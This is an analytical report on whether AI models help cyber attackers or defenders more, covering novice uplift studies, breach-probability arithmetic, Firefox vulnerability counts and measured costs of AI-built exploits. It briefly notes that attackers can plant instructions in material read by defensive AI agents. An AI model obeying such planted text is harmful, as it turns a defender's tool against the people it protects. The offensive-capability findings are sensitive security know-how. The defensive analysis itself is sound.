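People who expect attackers to gain often claim both that AI makes skilled attackers faster and that it lets unskilled people carry out attacks they couldn't before. Either could be true without the other. If only experts benefit, the same groups can attack more targets and find more zero-days, which threatens even well-run organizations. If beginners benefit, the number of attackers can grow quickly, and organizations that haven't fixed known flaws are most at risk.

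The evidence for the claim about beginners changed sharply within a year. In an earlier RAND study, people with 2025 chatbots did not perform significantly better on hacking challenges than people without them. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

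This is strong evidence that beginners can now carry out technical tasks they couldn't do before, but weaker evidence that they can complete real attacks, because nobody was defending the test systems. A real attacker also has to choose a target, avoid arrest and get paid.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that attackers who are experts in AI but not in hacking could run open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone use them without the developer's safeguards. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is still a good measure of the danger they pose. They analyzed 13,873 observations of malicious activity for Anthropic and found that the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in using AI to run attacks with little human direction.

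### Whether one flaw is enough

The best-known argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) adds that if the best models remain expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they own, while an attacker can pay to examine one promising part. The maker of widely used software can reduce this problem by searching once on behalf of all its customers, but each organization still has to examine its own settings and custom programs.

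Sometimes an attacker needs only one flaw. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, which let outsiders read other users' private data directly from web servers. More often, an attacker has to get past several barriers unnoticed, such as a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behavior. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs," meaning that the attacker can take any path but must pass every barrier on it.

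If an attacker can try m paths with n barriers each, and passes each barrier independently with probability p, the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. The figures below are invented and are based on one attempt on each path.

| Illustrative case | Chance of passing each barrier | Barriers per path | Paths | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5 | 20 | 47% |
| AI helps the attacker pass barriers | 70% | 5 | 20 | 97% |
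| Defender then doubles the barriers | 70% | 10 | 20 | 44% |
| Defender instead closes 17 paths | 70% | 5 | 3 | 42% |

The last row reflects an advantage the slogan leaves out, which is that defenders decide which systems connect to the internet, who may use them and what software they run. Lohn notes that they can also slow an intruder down, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. An intruder can't easily run a large AI model inside the network, or send a gigabyte of software elsewhere for analysis, without risking discovery. This control protects an organization's internal systems, but it doesn't stop attackers from studying open-source code on their own computers.

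Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and a 27 percent chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out. With no risk of detection, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With detection, the attacker has only a 10 percent chance of getting in before being shut out, no matter how many attempts they can afford. But Lohn observes that AI may also increase the number of independent attackers. If ten of them try, the chance that at least one gets in is about 65 percent.

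Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that dividing a network into separate compartments may stop a sudden attack but will fail against AI tools that keep improving, because defenders would have to increase their investment just as quickly. Whether they would have to depends on how the tools improve. If attackers only double their attempts each year and each barrier stops half of them, defenders can keep up by adding one independent barrier a year. Adding barriers helps much less if AI makes each one easy to pass. Irregular accepts that each layer of defense reduces what an attacker gains from further effort.

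It is unclear how well AI agents can stay hidden. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favor defense because it is good at detection and poor at deception. But *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that attackers can mislead defensive agents, for example by planting instructions in the material the agents read.

### What would have to be true

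Attackers would gain more overall only if they got models nearly as capable as the defenders' before defenders could fix most of the flaws. The two sides would also have to find largely different flaws. Potter and colleagues suggest that they may, because AI models explore code partly at random. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more overlap between the flaws each side finds would favor defenders.

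AI would also have to shorten attacks by more than it shortens the whole repair process, including installation. Agents would have to get past watchful defenders often enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. Beginners would add much to the danger only if they could turn access into money or damage without help from experienced criminals. If all this is true, the number of successful attacks should rise even as software makers fix more flaws.

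## The case that defenders gain more in the long run

Anthropic, Mozilla and some other software makers expect AI to favor defenders eventually. They reason that a program has a limited number of serious flaws, and that its maker can look for them before attackers do and fix each one for everyone who installs the update. Anthropic expects developers to catch flaws before they release software, which would make important code much safer and hacking much rarer. But it expects a risky period first, while models find flaws faster than people fix them. Google is acting on a similar view. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome browser team uses AI to find, triage and patch flaws, and has sped up its updates.

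Others who maintain important software are less sure. Josh Aas works at ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, a free service that helps websites encrypt their traffic. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Aas doubts that human researchers would now be better than AI at reducing the flaws in a body of code, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

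### What makers can do that attackers can't

A company that sells a closed program has the source code, which attackers usually lack. It can scan each change before release, when a flaw hasn't yet harmed anyone and a faulty fix can't interrupt a customer's work. It can also redesign a part of the program that keeps failing.

Attackers can also read the code of open-source programs such as Mozilla's Firefox browser, so the maker's advantage comes mostly from timing. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes plans to have AI examine each change as it enters the code. A flaw caught at that point never reaches most users, and nobody has to install a fix for it.

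Mozilla already had much of what it needed. After fixing the first flaws that Anthropic reported in February, its engineers built their own harness on top of the systems they used for fuzzing. Each AI agent searched one file and had to demonstrate any suspected flaw with a working test. More than 100 people still contributed code to the effort. A small software maker can pay for the same model but doesn't have a hundred engineers. By late May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were recent.

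### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

All this gives defenders a lasting advantage only if serious flaws can run out. Flaws are sparse if a program has so few that fixing one noticeably reduces what is left for attackers, and dense if so many remain that fixing one makes almost no difference.

Suppose a program's maker fixes 271 of its flaws, and an attacker secretly knows ten of the original flaws, chosen at random. If the program had 500 flaws to begin with, the fixes remove about five of the attacker's ten. If it had 10,000, they probably remove none.

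The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has, including those nobody has found. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of flaws found in both searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so they overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

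Before AI, researchers disagreed about how often two parties found the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated 5.7 percent a year from one private group's stockpile. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were independently rediscovered within a year. The estimates may differ partly because the private group's experts kept flaws that were hard to find, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws that someone had reported. Neither figure proves that flaws were plentiful, because rediscovery is also rare when few people are looking.

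AI may raise the rediscovery rate, but in Firefox, at least, one model's search left many flaws for another to find. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on flaws that an OpenAI model had found in a browser Mozilla had been scanning for months. Estimating the total number of flaws would also require knowing how many flaws OpenAI's model found that Mozilla already knew about.

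Research on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also suggests a large supply of undiscovered flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University, who found about 300 flaws with older GPT models. They found about 600 after improving how the models worked through the code, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of past flaws. Their benchmark was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had reportedly found 479. The team's first search had evidently missed most of the flaws, and the team eventually found them faster than it could report them.

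But Tony Anscombe, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, thinks discoveries of vulnerabilities may peak and then decline, because AI might eventually work through even thirty years of old software. He concedes that this could be too optimistic.

### How long it would take to find every flaw

Majumdar and Chavan's theorem about closing a fixed set of weaknesses can also be used to estimate how long depletion would take. They wrote it about attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that manipulate a chatbot, but it also applies to a fixed set of N software flaws if the fixes last. Let r be the minimum chance that one round of testing finds and fixes any particular remaining flaw.

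The chance that a particular flaw survives one round is at most 1 − r, so the chance that it survives t rounds is at most (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the N flaws survives can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, which is at most N(1 − r)ᵗ. It follows that after

t = ln(N/d)/r

rounds, the probability that every flaw is gone is at least 1 − d. With 1,000 flaws, a 1 percent chance per round and d = 0.05, the defender needs about 990 rounds to be 95 percent sure that none is left. That would take 2.7 years at one round a day, or 19 years at one a week.

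The number of rounds the defender needs grows slowly with the number of flaws. With 10,000 flaws instead of 1,000, the defender needs about 1,220 rounds, or 23 percent more. Halving the chance of finding each flaw doubles the time. Much of the time is spent on the last few flaws. If every flaw has exactly a 1 percent chance of being found per round, the defender removes about 990 of the 1,000 in the first 460 rounds, and needs another 530 rounds to be reasonably sure of having removed the last ten.

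In real programs, some flaws are much harder to find than others, and the hardest ones determine how long the search takes. The flaws Mozilla fixed in the spring of 2026 included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Some were in code that people had already fuzzed extensively. The older methods had almost no chance of finding flaws like these, so more years of the same testing would have achieved little. A better model raises that chance, but it may also find flaws that nobody knew the program had. So even after one model stops finding flaws, the next may find more.

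If nobody maintains a program any more, r is zero no matter how good the model is, because nobody fixes what it finds.

### What happened to the Firefox counts

Firefox is a partial test of whether flaws are running out, because Mozilla has scanned it with AI repeatedly since February 2026. During 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month. Anthropic then tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the browser and sent 112 reports in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws.

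The number of security flaws Mozilla fixed each month rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, and to 423 in April. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Of the other 152 flaws fixed in April, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 through other internal searches, most of which also used AI.

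A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, but not necessarily that an attacker could use it to take over the browser. Mozilla bases the rating mainly on the type of crash a flaw causes, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape the sandbox, a restricted process in which Firefox runs each website's code. The 271 fixes therefore removed far fewer than 271 separate ways into a user's computer.

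If Mozilla had found and fixed most of the serious flaws, later releases should have contained fewer fixes, but the published counts are hard to compare.

| Firefox release in 2026 | Published count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (April) | 271 | Only flaws found with Mythos Preview |
| 152 (June) | 40 | Entries in the security advisory, including three that each cover several flaws |
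| 153 (July) | 63 | Entries in the security advisory, including three that each cover several flaws |
| 158 (October) | 77 | All flaws listed for the release |
| 159 (October) | 167 | All flaws listed for the release |

The apparent drop after April is misleading. Mozilla combined an unknown number of internally discovered flaws into three of the entries for Firefox 152 (Mozilla, 2026) and did the same for Firefox 153 (Mozilla, 2026). In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 flaws. A count of 40 entries could therefore represent more or far fewer fixes than the 271 in April.

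The increase in October is also hard to interpret. The first October figure comes from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), and the second from OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). At some point before November, Mozilla started publishing a separate entry for each memory error its own staff found, which raises the count. It also began releasing new versions every two weeks, which lowers the count per release. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

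Even so, the two October releases together fixed at least 244 flaws, fewer than the 423 in April but still around ten times the usual monthly number in 2025. After eight months of scanning, there were still many flaws to find. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reported in November that security fixes took up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Ajit Varma, who leads Firefox, was still fairly optimistic because he thought AI was advancing fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before attackers used them.

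Other software makers also fixed more flaws over the summer. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June, according to 何. WeLiveSecurity reported that Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 CVE entries in April and 622 in July.

These counts mix the effects of better models, more searching and newly written code. To test more cleanly whether a program's flaws are running out, researchers could run one model repeatedly on the same version of the program, fix everything it finds before running it again, and measure how quickly new serious flaws become rare. They could then search the same code with a newer model to see how much the first had missed.

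### New code brings new flaws

Developers keep adding flaws as they change their programs, so they also have to remove flaws faster than they add them. If a program gains one flaw per round and each existing flaw has a 1 percent chance of being removed in that round, the number of flaws settles at about 100, because developers then remove one flaw per round on average. In general, the number settles at the flaws added per round divided by r, the chance that a given flaw is removed in a round.

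AI coding tools can increase the number of flaws by letting developers write more code. If developers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the example program ends up with about 200 flaws. Catching half of the new flaws before release would bring the number back to 100, and catching 90 percent would bring it down to 20. AI could therefore make software safer even as people write much more of it, provided they also use AI to check it.

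AI-written code may also have more flaws per line than code written by people. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, complete 89 programming tasks chosen because security mistakes were likely. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Given that choice of tasks and how greatly coding models have improved since then, the figure is a poor guide to AI-written code in 2026. But the study shows that code can do what a developer asked for and still be unsafe.

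A large software maker can require an AI scan of every change, ideally with a different model from the one that wrote the code, since a model may miss its own mistakes. Someone who builds a company's internal tool with AI may not scan it at all. Flaws could become rarer in browsers and operating systems but more common in small custom programs, which have no outside maker to scan them.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

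Software makers don't have to find every flaw one by one if they can prevent an entire class of them. Memory errors are the most important example. Programmers using C and C++ manage memory largely by hand, and a small mistake can make a program write past the end of the space reserved for some data or use memory it has already released. Attackers can sometimes use these mistakes to run their own code. OpenNET reported that most of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 were memory errors.

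Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or by stopping the program when the error happens. Catanzaro (2026) argues in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that developers need such languages because even experienced programmers can't reliably write secure code in C or C++. Catanzaro works on GNOME, a Linux desktop environment written mostly in unsafe languages.

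Replacing all the old code would be very expensive, but software makers can gain a lot by changing only how they write new code. Google's Android team began doing this around 2019. The company's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although much of the old code remained in use. Google explains that flaws are concentrated in new code because people have had more time to find and fix those in old code. It estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. This is some of the better evidence that code has fewer flaws left as people find and fix them, though the estimate is based on flaws people could find before today's models existed.

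Memory-safe languages don't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Mozilla's list for Firefox 153 includes flaws that weakened the barriers between websites and others that could make the browser display a misleading address. A program can have either kind of flaw without misusing memory.

Protections built into a program can also make a class of flaws useless to attackers. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects that its more trusted code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default, rather than fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches for flaws, they saw that the models had tried this method of escape many times and failed. The change also protects against flaws of this kind that nobody has found.

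Such protections can have flaws of their own. One report Mozilla published described a way to escape RLBox, a tool Firefox uses to isolate components written by other developers. Makers still have to test their protections, but a protection used throughout a program has much less code to check than the whole program.

### Defending systems that are already running

Most of these advantages belong to software makers. The people who run the software have to protect systems that are in use and often under attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI could do this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests.

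In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with known types of weakness. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The 23 matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

| Result | Share of the 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
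| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when success meant fixing a single flaw. This advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running. Some broke a service while fixing a flaw, and others broke one by changing unrelated settings. A software maker who makes such a mistake before release can correct it without interrupting anybody's work.

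The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' success rate on either of the stricter measures. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the true success rate of defenders who had to keep services running could have been anywhere from about 20 percentage points below the attackers' rate to about 14 points above it. The strictest measure also counts a defense as successful when the attacker failed to find a way in.

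The contest differed from real defense in ways that could have helped either side. Defenders had full administrative access to their computers, while attackers started with only a network address. But defenders had 15 minutes to understand an unfamiliar system, whereas real administrators may have known theirs for years. Some of the researchers also worked for Alias Robotics, which developed the software that ran the agents. The agents had no chance to spend months before the match searching the programs' source code, the work from which Anthropic and Mozilla expect defenders to gain most.

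## The case that cheaper exploits change less than expected

Some security researchers doubt that cheaper exploits will add much to the total harm from cyberattacks. They think attackers already had more exploits than they could use, and that other things held them back, such as finding worthwhile victims, turning access into money and avoiding arrest. Much of the evidence comes from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Its researcher Patrick Garrity concluded in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that AI's abilities in this area "have been overhyped relative to the evidence available today," and called their impact so far real but modest.

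### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* compares the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added to its list of known exploited flaws in 2025 with the roughly 4,000 new flaws rated critical that year. The first number is about 6 percent of the second, but the comparison is rough because CISA's list also includes older flaws and flaws with lower ratings. The 240 additions equal only half a percent of the roughly 48,000 flaws published that year.

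Other organizations count more exploited flaws than CISA does. For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* listed 239, and Garrity counted 495. All these figures are minimums, since some attacks go unnoticed. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list, about 420 of them new that year.

| Source | Period | Exploited flaws | Compared with | Share |
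|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin, from CISA's list | 2025 | About 240 | About 4,000 critical flaws | 6% |
| VulnCheck | 2025 | About 420 | About 48,000 published flaws | 0.9% |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 239 | 21,667 published flaws | 1.1% |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | 495 | All flaws published in the period | 1.4% |

The share also depends on how many minor flaws enter the catalog. In SafeBreach's *The Mythos Hype Index* (2026), a podcast recorded in May, the security engineer Adrian Culley said the catalog had grown largely because more organizations can now add entries. Two companies that focus on plugins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, added 44 percent of the 2024 entries. But attackers do exploit such flaws. A third of the exploited flaws Garrity counted were in programs for managing websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

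### Too little time or no need for more

Chauvin thinks the share is low mainly because attackers didn't have time to exploit all the flaws worth exploiting. Murphy and Stone's argument about poorly defended organizations rests on a similar premise, that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If this is right, AI removes that limit. Chauvin expects attackers to end up exploiting every flaw they could exploit, and thinks AI-run intrusions might raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

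The other explanation is that attackers had no use for more exploits. Flashpoint found that 19 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, or about 4,100, already had public or working exploit code. Even if all 239 exploited flaws were among them, attackers used only about one in 17. Many public exploits don't work, and VulnCheck attributes much of their recent growth to AI-generated code, some of it useless or misleading. But if only a quarter of the 4,100 flaws had exploits that worked, attackers could still have exploited more than four times as many flaws as they did.

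A criminal group can use one good exploit for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit works against 5,000 companies and the group has enough staff to break into and extort 100 a year. Even if 90 percent of the companies install the patch, the remaining 500 would keep the group busy for five years. A second exploit would add little to the group's income, even if it were free.

That changes if AI also breaks in and extorts victims. A group that could handle 10,000 companies a year would get through the remaining 500 in less than three weeks, and would then need another exploit. Attackers may therefore have had enough exploits only because the rest of each attack was slow. The many unused exploits suggest that Chauvin's shortage of time was mostly in carrying out attacks, since someone had already done much of the work of writing exploits.

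The two explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen as attackers get capable AI agents.

| What to measure | If attackers lacked time | If attackers had enough exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | A sharp rise, including many flaws attackers used to ignore | Little change, or new flaws replacing old ones |
| Organizations attacked | A rise, especially among smaller ones | Little change until the later stages of an attack also get cheaper |
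| Effect of making exploits harder to build | Fewer attacks | A switch to passwords, deception or older exploits |

The number of exploited flaws alone can't show whether cheaper exploits lead to more victims. The count rises when attackers replace old exploits with new ones, even if they reach no more victims than before. It also doesn't reflect the extra victims when an agent uses one exploit against thousands of small companies.

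The sudden increase in published flaws in 2026 was a partial test of this argument. In June, notable organizations published around 1,550 flaws rated high or critical. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization, put this at more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Garrity found that the number of exploited flaws rose much more slowly than the number published, and that attackers began using about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, as in earlier years. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

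These results count against the fear that more published flaws will automatically mean more attacks. But they don't show which explanation is right, because attackers would leave new flaws unused whether they had no time even for the ones they know about or already had enough exploits. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later, and that the rate of exploitation could increase as more people get access to the strongest models.

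### Ways in that need no new flaw

Many attackers log in with a stolen password or persuade an employee to give them access instead of exploiting a software flaw. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarizes a 2026 Verizon study of more than 22,000 breaches. In 31 percent of them, attackers got in by exploiting a known vulnerability. If cheaper exploits doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 31 percent.

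The same study is also evidence against this view. Exploitation had become the most common way in, and its share had risen from about 20 percent a year earlier. The flaws were already known, so attackers could have gained from cheaper N-day exploits even if they had no use for more zero-days. Xiao and colleagues point out that much of the real harm from hacking comes from flaws that already have a patch.

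Ransomware groups do use new flaws. VulnCheck found that 56.4 percent of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. About a third of the ransomware-linked flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the groups using them must have had private ones. Ransomware groups, which do some of the most damage, may therefore have more use for new exploits than the average attacker.

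Attacks on supermarket refrigerators may be an example of serious harm without a new flaw. *Cybersecurity hack caused supermarket fridges to heat up* (Gibson, 2026) reports that an attack on the weekend before October 13, 2026, affected hundreds of stores in France and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers forced the refrigerators to keep defrosting, a normal function that removes ice. *Supermarket Freezers Across Europe Hit By Second Suspected Cyberattack* (Slashdot, 2026) quoted a Guardian report that put the food losses in the millions of euros.

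On November 2, stores in several more countries reported similar trouble. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) describes freezers that reached 50°C at a store in Stockholm, disruption at 15 Carrefour stores in Belgium, and a butcher near Antwerp who lost an estimated €15,000 worth of meat. In the Netherlands, the equipment supplier Danfoss knew of at least 17 affected businesses, including butchers and neighborhood shops. A skilled attacker would once have had little reason to choose such small targets.

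Nobody had confirmed how the attackers got in. On November 3, officials were still trying to understand the attacks, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The attackers needed no new flaw to misuse the defrost function, but they may have needed one to reach the controls. In Ireland, the retailer Musgrave said the problem affected only one refrigeration model. That is consistent with a flaw in the model, but also with its owners sharing a password or remote-access service.

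### Turning access into money

A criminal who breaks into a company still has to make money from the break-in. GRC, which produces the podcast *Security Now*, describes a dramatic fall in the share of ransoms that victims pay. It says more companies refuse because hacks have become so common that they are no longer very embarrassing. This gives attackers a reason to choose victims with more to lose, such as law firms that hold clients' secrets.

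If the share of victims who pay falls from 60 to 20 percent, a successful break-in is worth two thirds less on average. In the earlier illustrative case of a group with 400 targets, a cheaper exploit alone reduced the break-even value of a victim by only 9 percent, so that drop in payments would more than cancel the saving. Cheaper exploits also don't obviously reduce the risk of arrest, since a group that attacks ten times as many companies gives the police ten times as many chances to catch a mistake.

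But the later stages of an attack are getting easier too. A hacker who can't run an extortion scheme can sell the access to a group that can. Culley, citing Mandiant, put the median handover from such a seller to a ransomware group at 22 seconds in 2025, down from hours a year earlier. Anthropic found that hackers were using AI for some of the most harmful steps inside a victim's network, such as collecting passwords and moving to other computers. It also found that the most skilled hackers were no longer the only ones who could manage every stage of an attack.

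Some attackers, such as a government that wants to disrupt another country or a vandal who wants to spoil food, don't need to make money. They need only access and a way to do damage, so limits on ransom payments don't restrain them, and cheaper exploits could matter more to them than to ordinary criminals.

### Metasploit and Shodan

Hacking tools had become much easier to use before AI, without the collapse that some people feared. Metasploit, a free program that the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, lets someone with little knowledge choose a ready-made exploit, enter a target and run it. Shodan, launched in 2009, is a search engine for internet-connected devices, so users can look for exposed computers without scanning for them. Culley noted that for more than a decade, such tools had been able to scan all of the older internet address system, about four billion addresses,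 in under an hour.

Neither tool gave every amateur the means to cause a catastrophe, and security teams adopted both to check their own systems. But the tools are a weak precedent for AI, because cybercrime grew greatly in the same years and it is hard to tell how much they contributed. They also left the difficult decisions to the user. If a Metasploit exploit failed, or worked and opened up an unfamiliar network, a beginner often had no idea what to do next, whereas an AI agent can try something else.

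### WannaCry and the rare, powerful exploit

WannaCry is the best counterexample to the claim that attackers already had all the exploits they needed. It used EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which made an exploit that few organizations could have built available to anyone. WannaCry appeared the following month. CleverHans, a security research group, notes that it disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries through a single vulnerability. In June, another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit.

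*Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models how AI could help attackers build worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. The model centers on rare "elite exploits". An elite exploit spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of a computer and works against widely used software. Attackers can have thousands of ordinary exploits and still lack an elite one, so total harm could depend less on the price of the average exploit than on whether AI can produce elite ones.

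WannaCry also shows why a free exploit isn't always enough. It spread only among computers that lacked Microsoft's patch, and it collected so little ransom that a profit-seeking criminal would have had little reason to copy it.

### Whether skeptics have changed their minds

Garrity was still skeptical in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) called AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws but questioned Anthropic's records of how many it had found and how serious they were. The article was about discoveries, so it added no new evidence on how attackers were using flaws. In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* had quoted Garrity's view that the strongest models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws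 first.

Bruce Schneier's position has shifted more. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* records that he dismissed the launch of Mythos Preview as a marketing stunt. By September 14, Schneier (2026) expected attackers to turn patches into exploits as soon as software makers published them, and agreed with Microsoft that users now had to install updates immediately. But he also considered the record number of patches a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

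Other skeptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests, without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, answers that many of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to separate the two models. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at building exploits. Epoch AI was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws, but concluded that if such models became widely available, organizations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

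## How cheap finding and exploiting flaws has become

The most detailed measurements of what exploits now cost come from the June 2026 N-day study by Xiao and colleagues, who tested how well Anthropic's models could turn patches for Firefox and Windows into working exploits. The strongest of these models was Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the results measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

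### From patch to exploit

The 18 Firefox patches all fixed flaws in the part of the browser that runs websites' JavaScript code. Each model had three attempts at each patch, with up to three million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, did so for 11 flaws, and Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, did so for two.

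The researchers then gave each model three attempts to turn each proof of concept into an exploit. An exploit succeeded if it read a secret from a file that a website's code should never be able to reach. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, and no other model wrote more than one. These times are for the fastest attempt on each patch, so an attacker would have to run all the attempts at once to match them. The study gives no dollar cost for the Firefox work.

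Mythos Preview was also more consistent. It produced a proof of concept in all 50 attempts for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

Windows is a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that could allow privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a computer gains more control over it. Mythos Preview produced 18 proofs of concept within six hours for about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for $15,700 in total, or just under $2,000 each. No other model built one. If the $15,700 covers three attempts at each of the 21 flaws, an attempt cost about $250, and most of the money went on flaws that never yielded an exploit.

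Before AI, the developers in Ablon and Bogart's records took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into an exploit, or about $17,700 in labor. The cost with AI is about a ninth of that. The comparison is rough, because those developers worked on zero-days, without a patch to guide them, and their exploits had to work outside a laboratory. The time required fell even more, from weeks to hours.

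The results also cast some doubt on how security teams decide what to fix first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of them. A proof of concept falls short of a full exploit, so most of these results don't contradict Microsoft's ratings. But the model also built a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

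### What the patch tests left out

Each of these exploits is only one part of an attack, so the $2,000 doesn't cover the cost of a whole one. The Firefox tests ran against the JavaScript engine alone. A real attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, usually with a second flaw, and get the victim to visit a web page. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who has already got into the computer.

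The tests also did not cover finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these steps take time and money, but argue that building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts.

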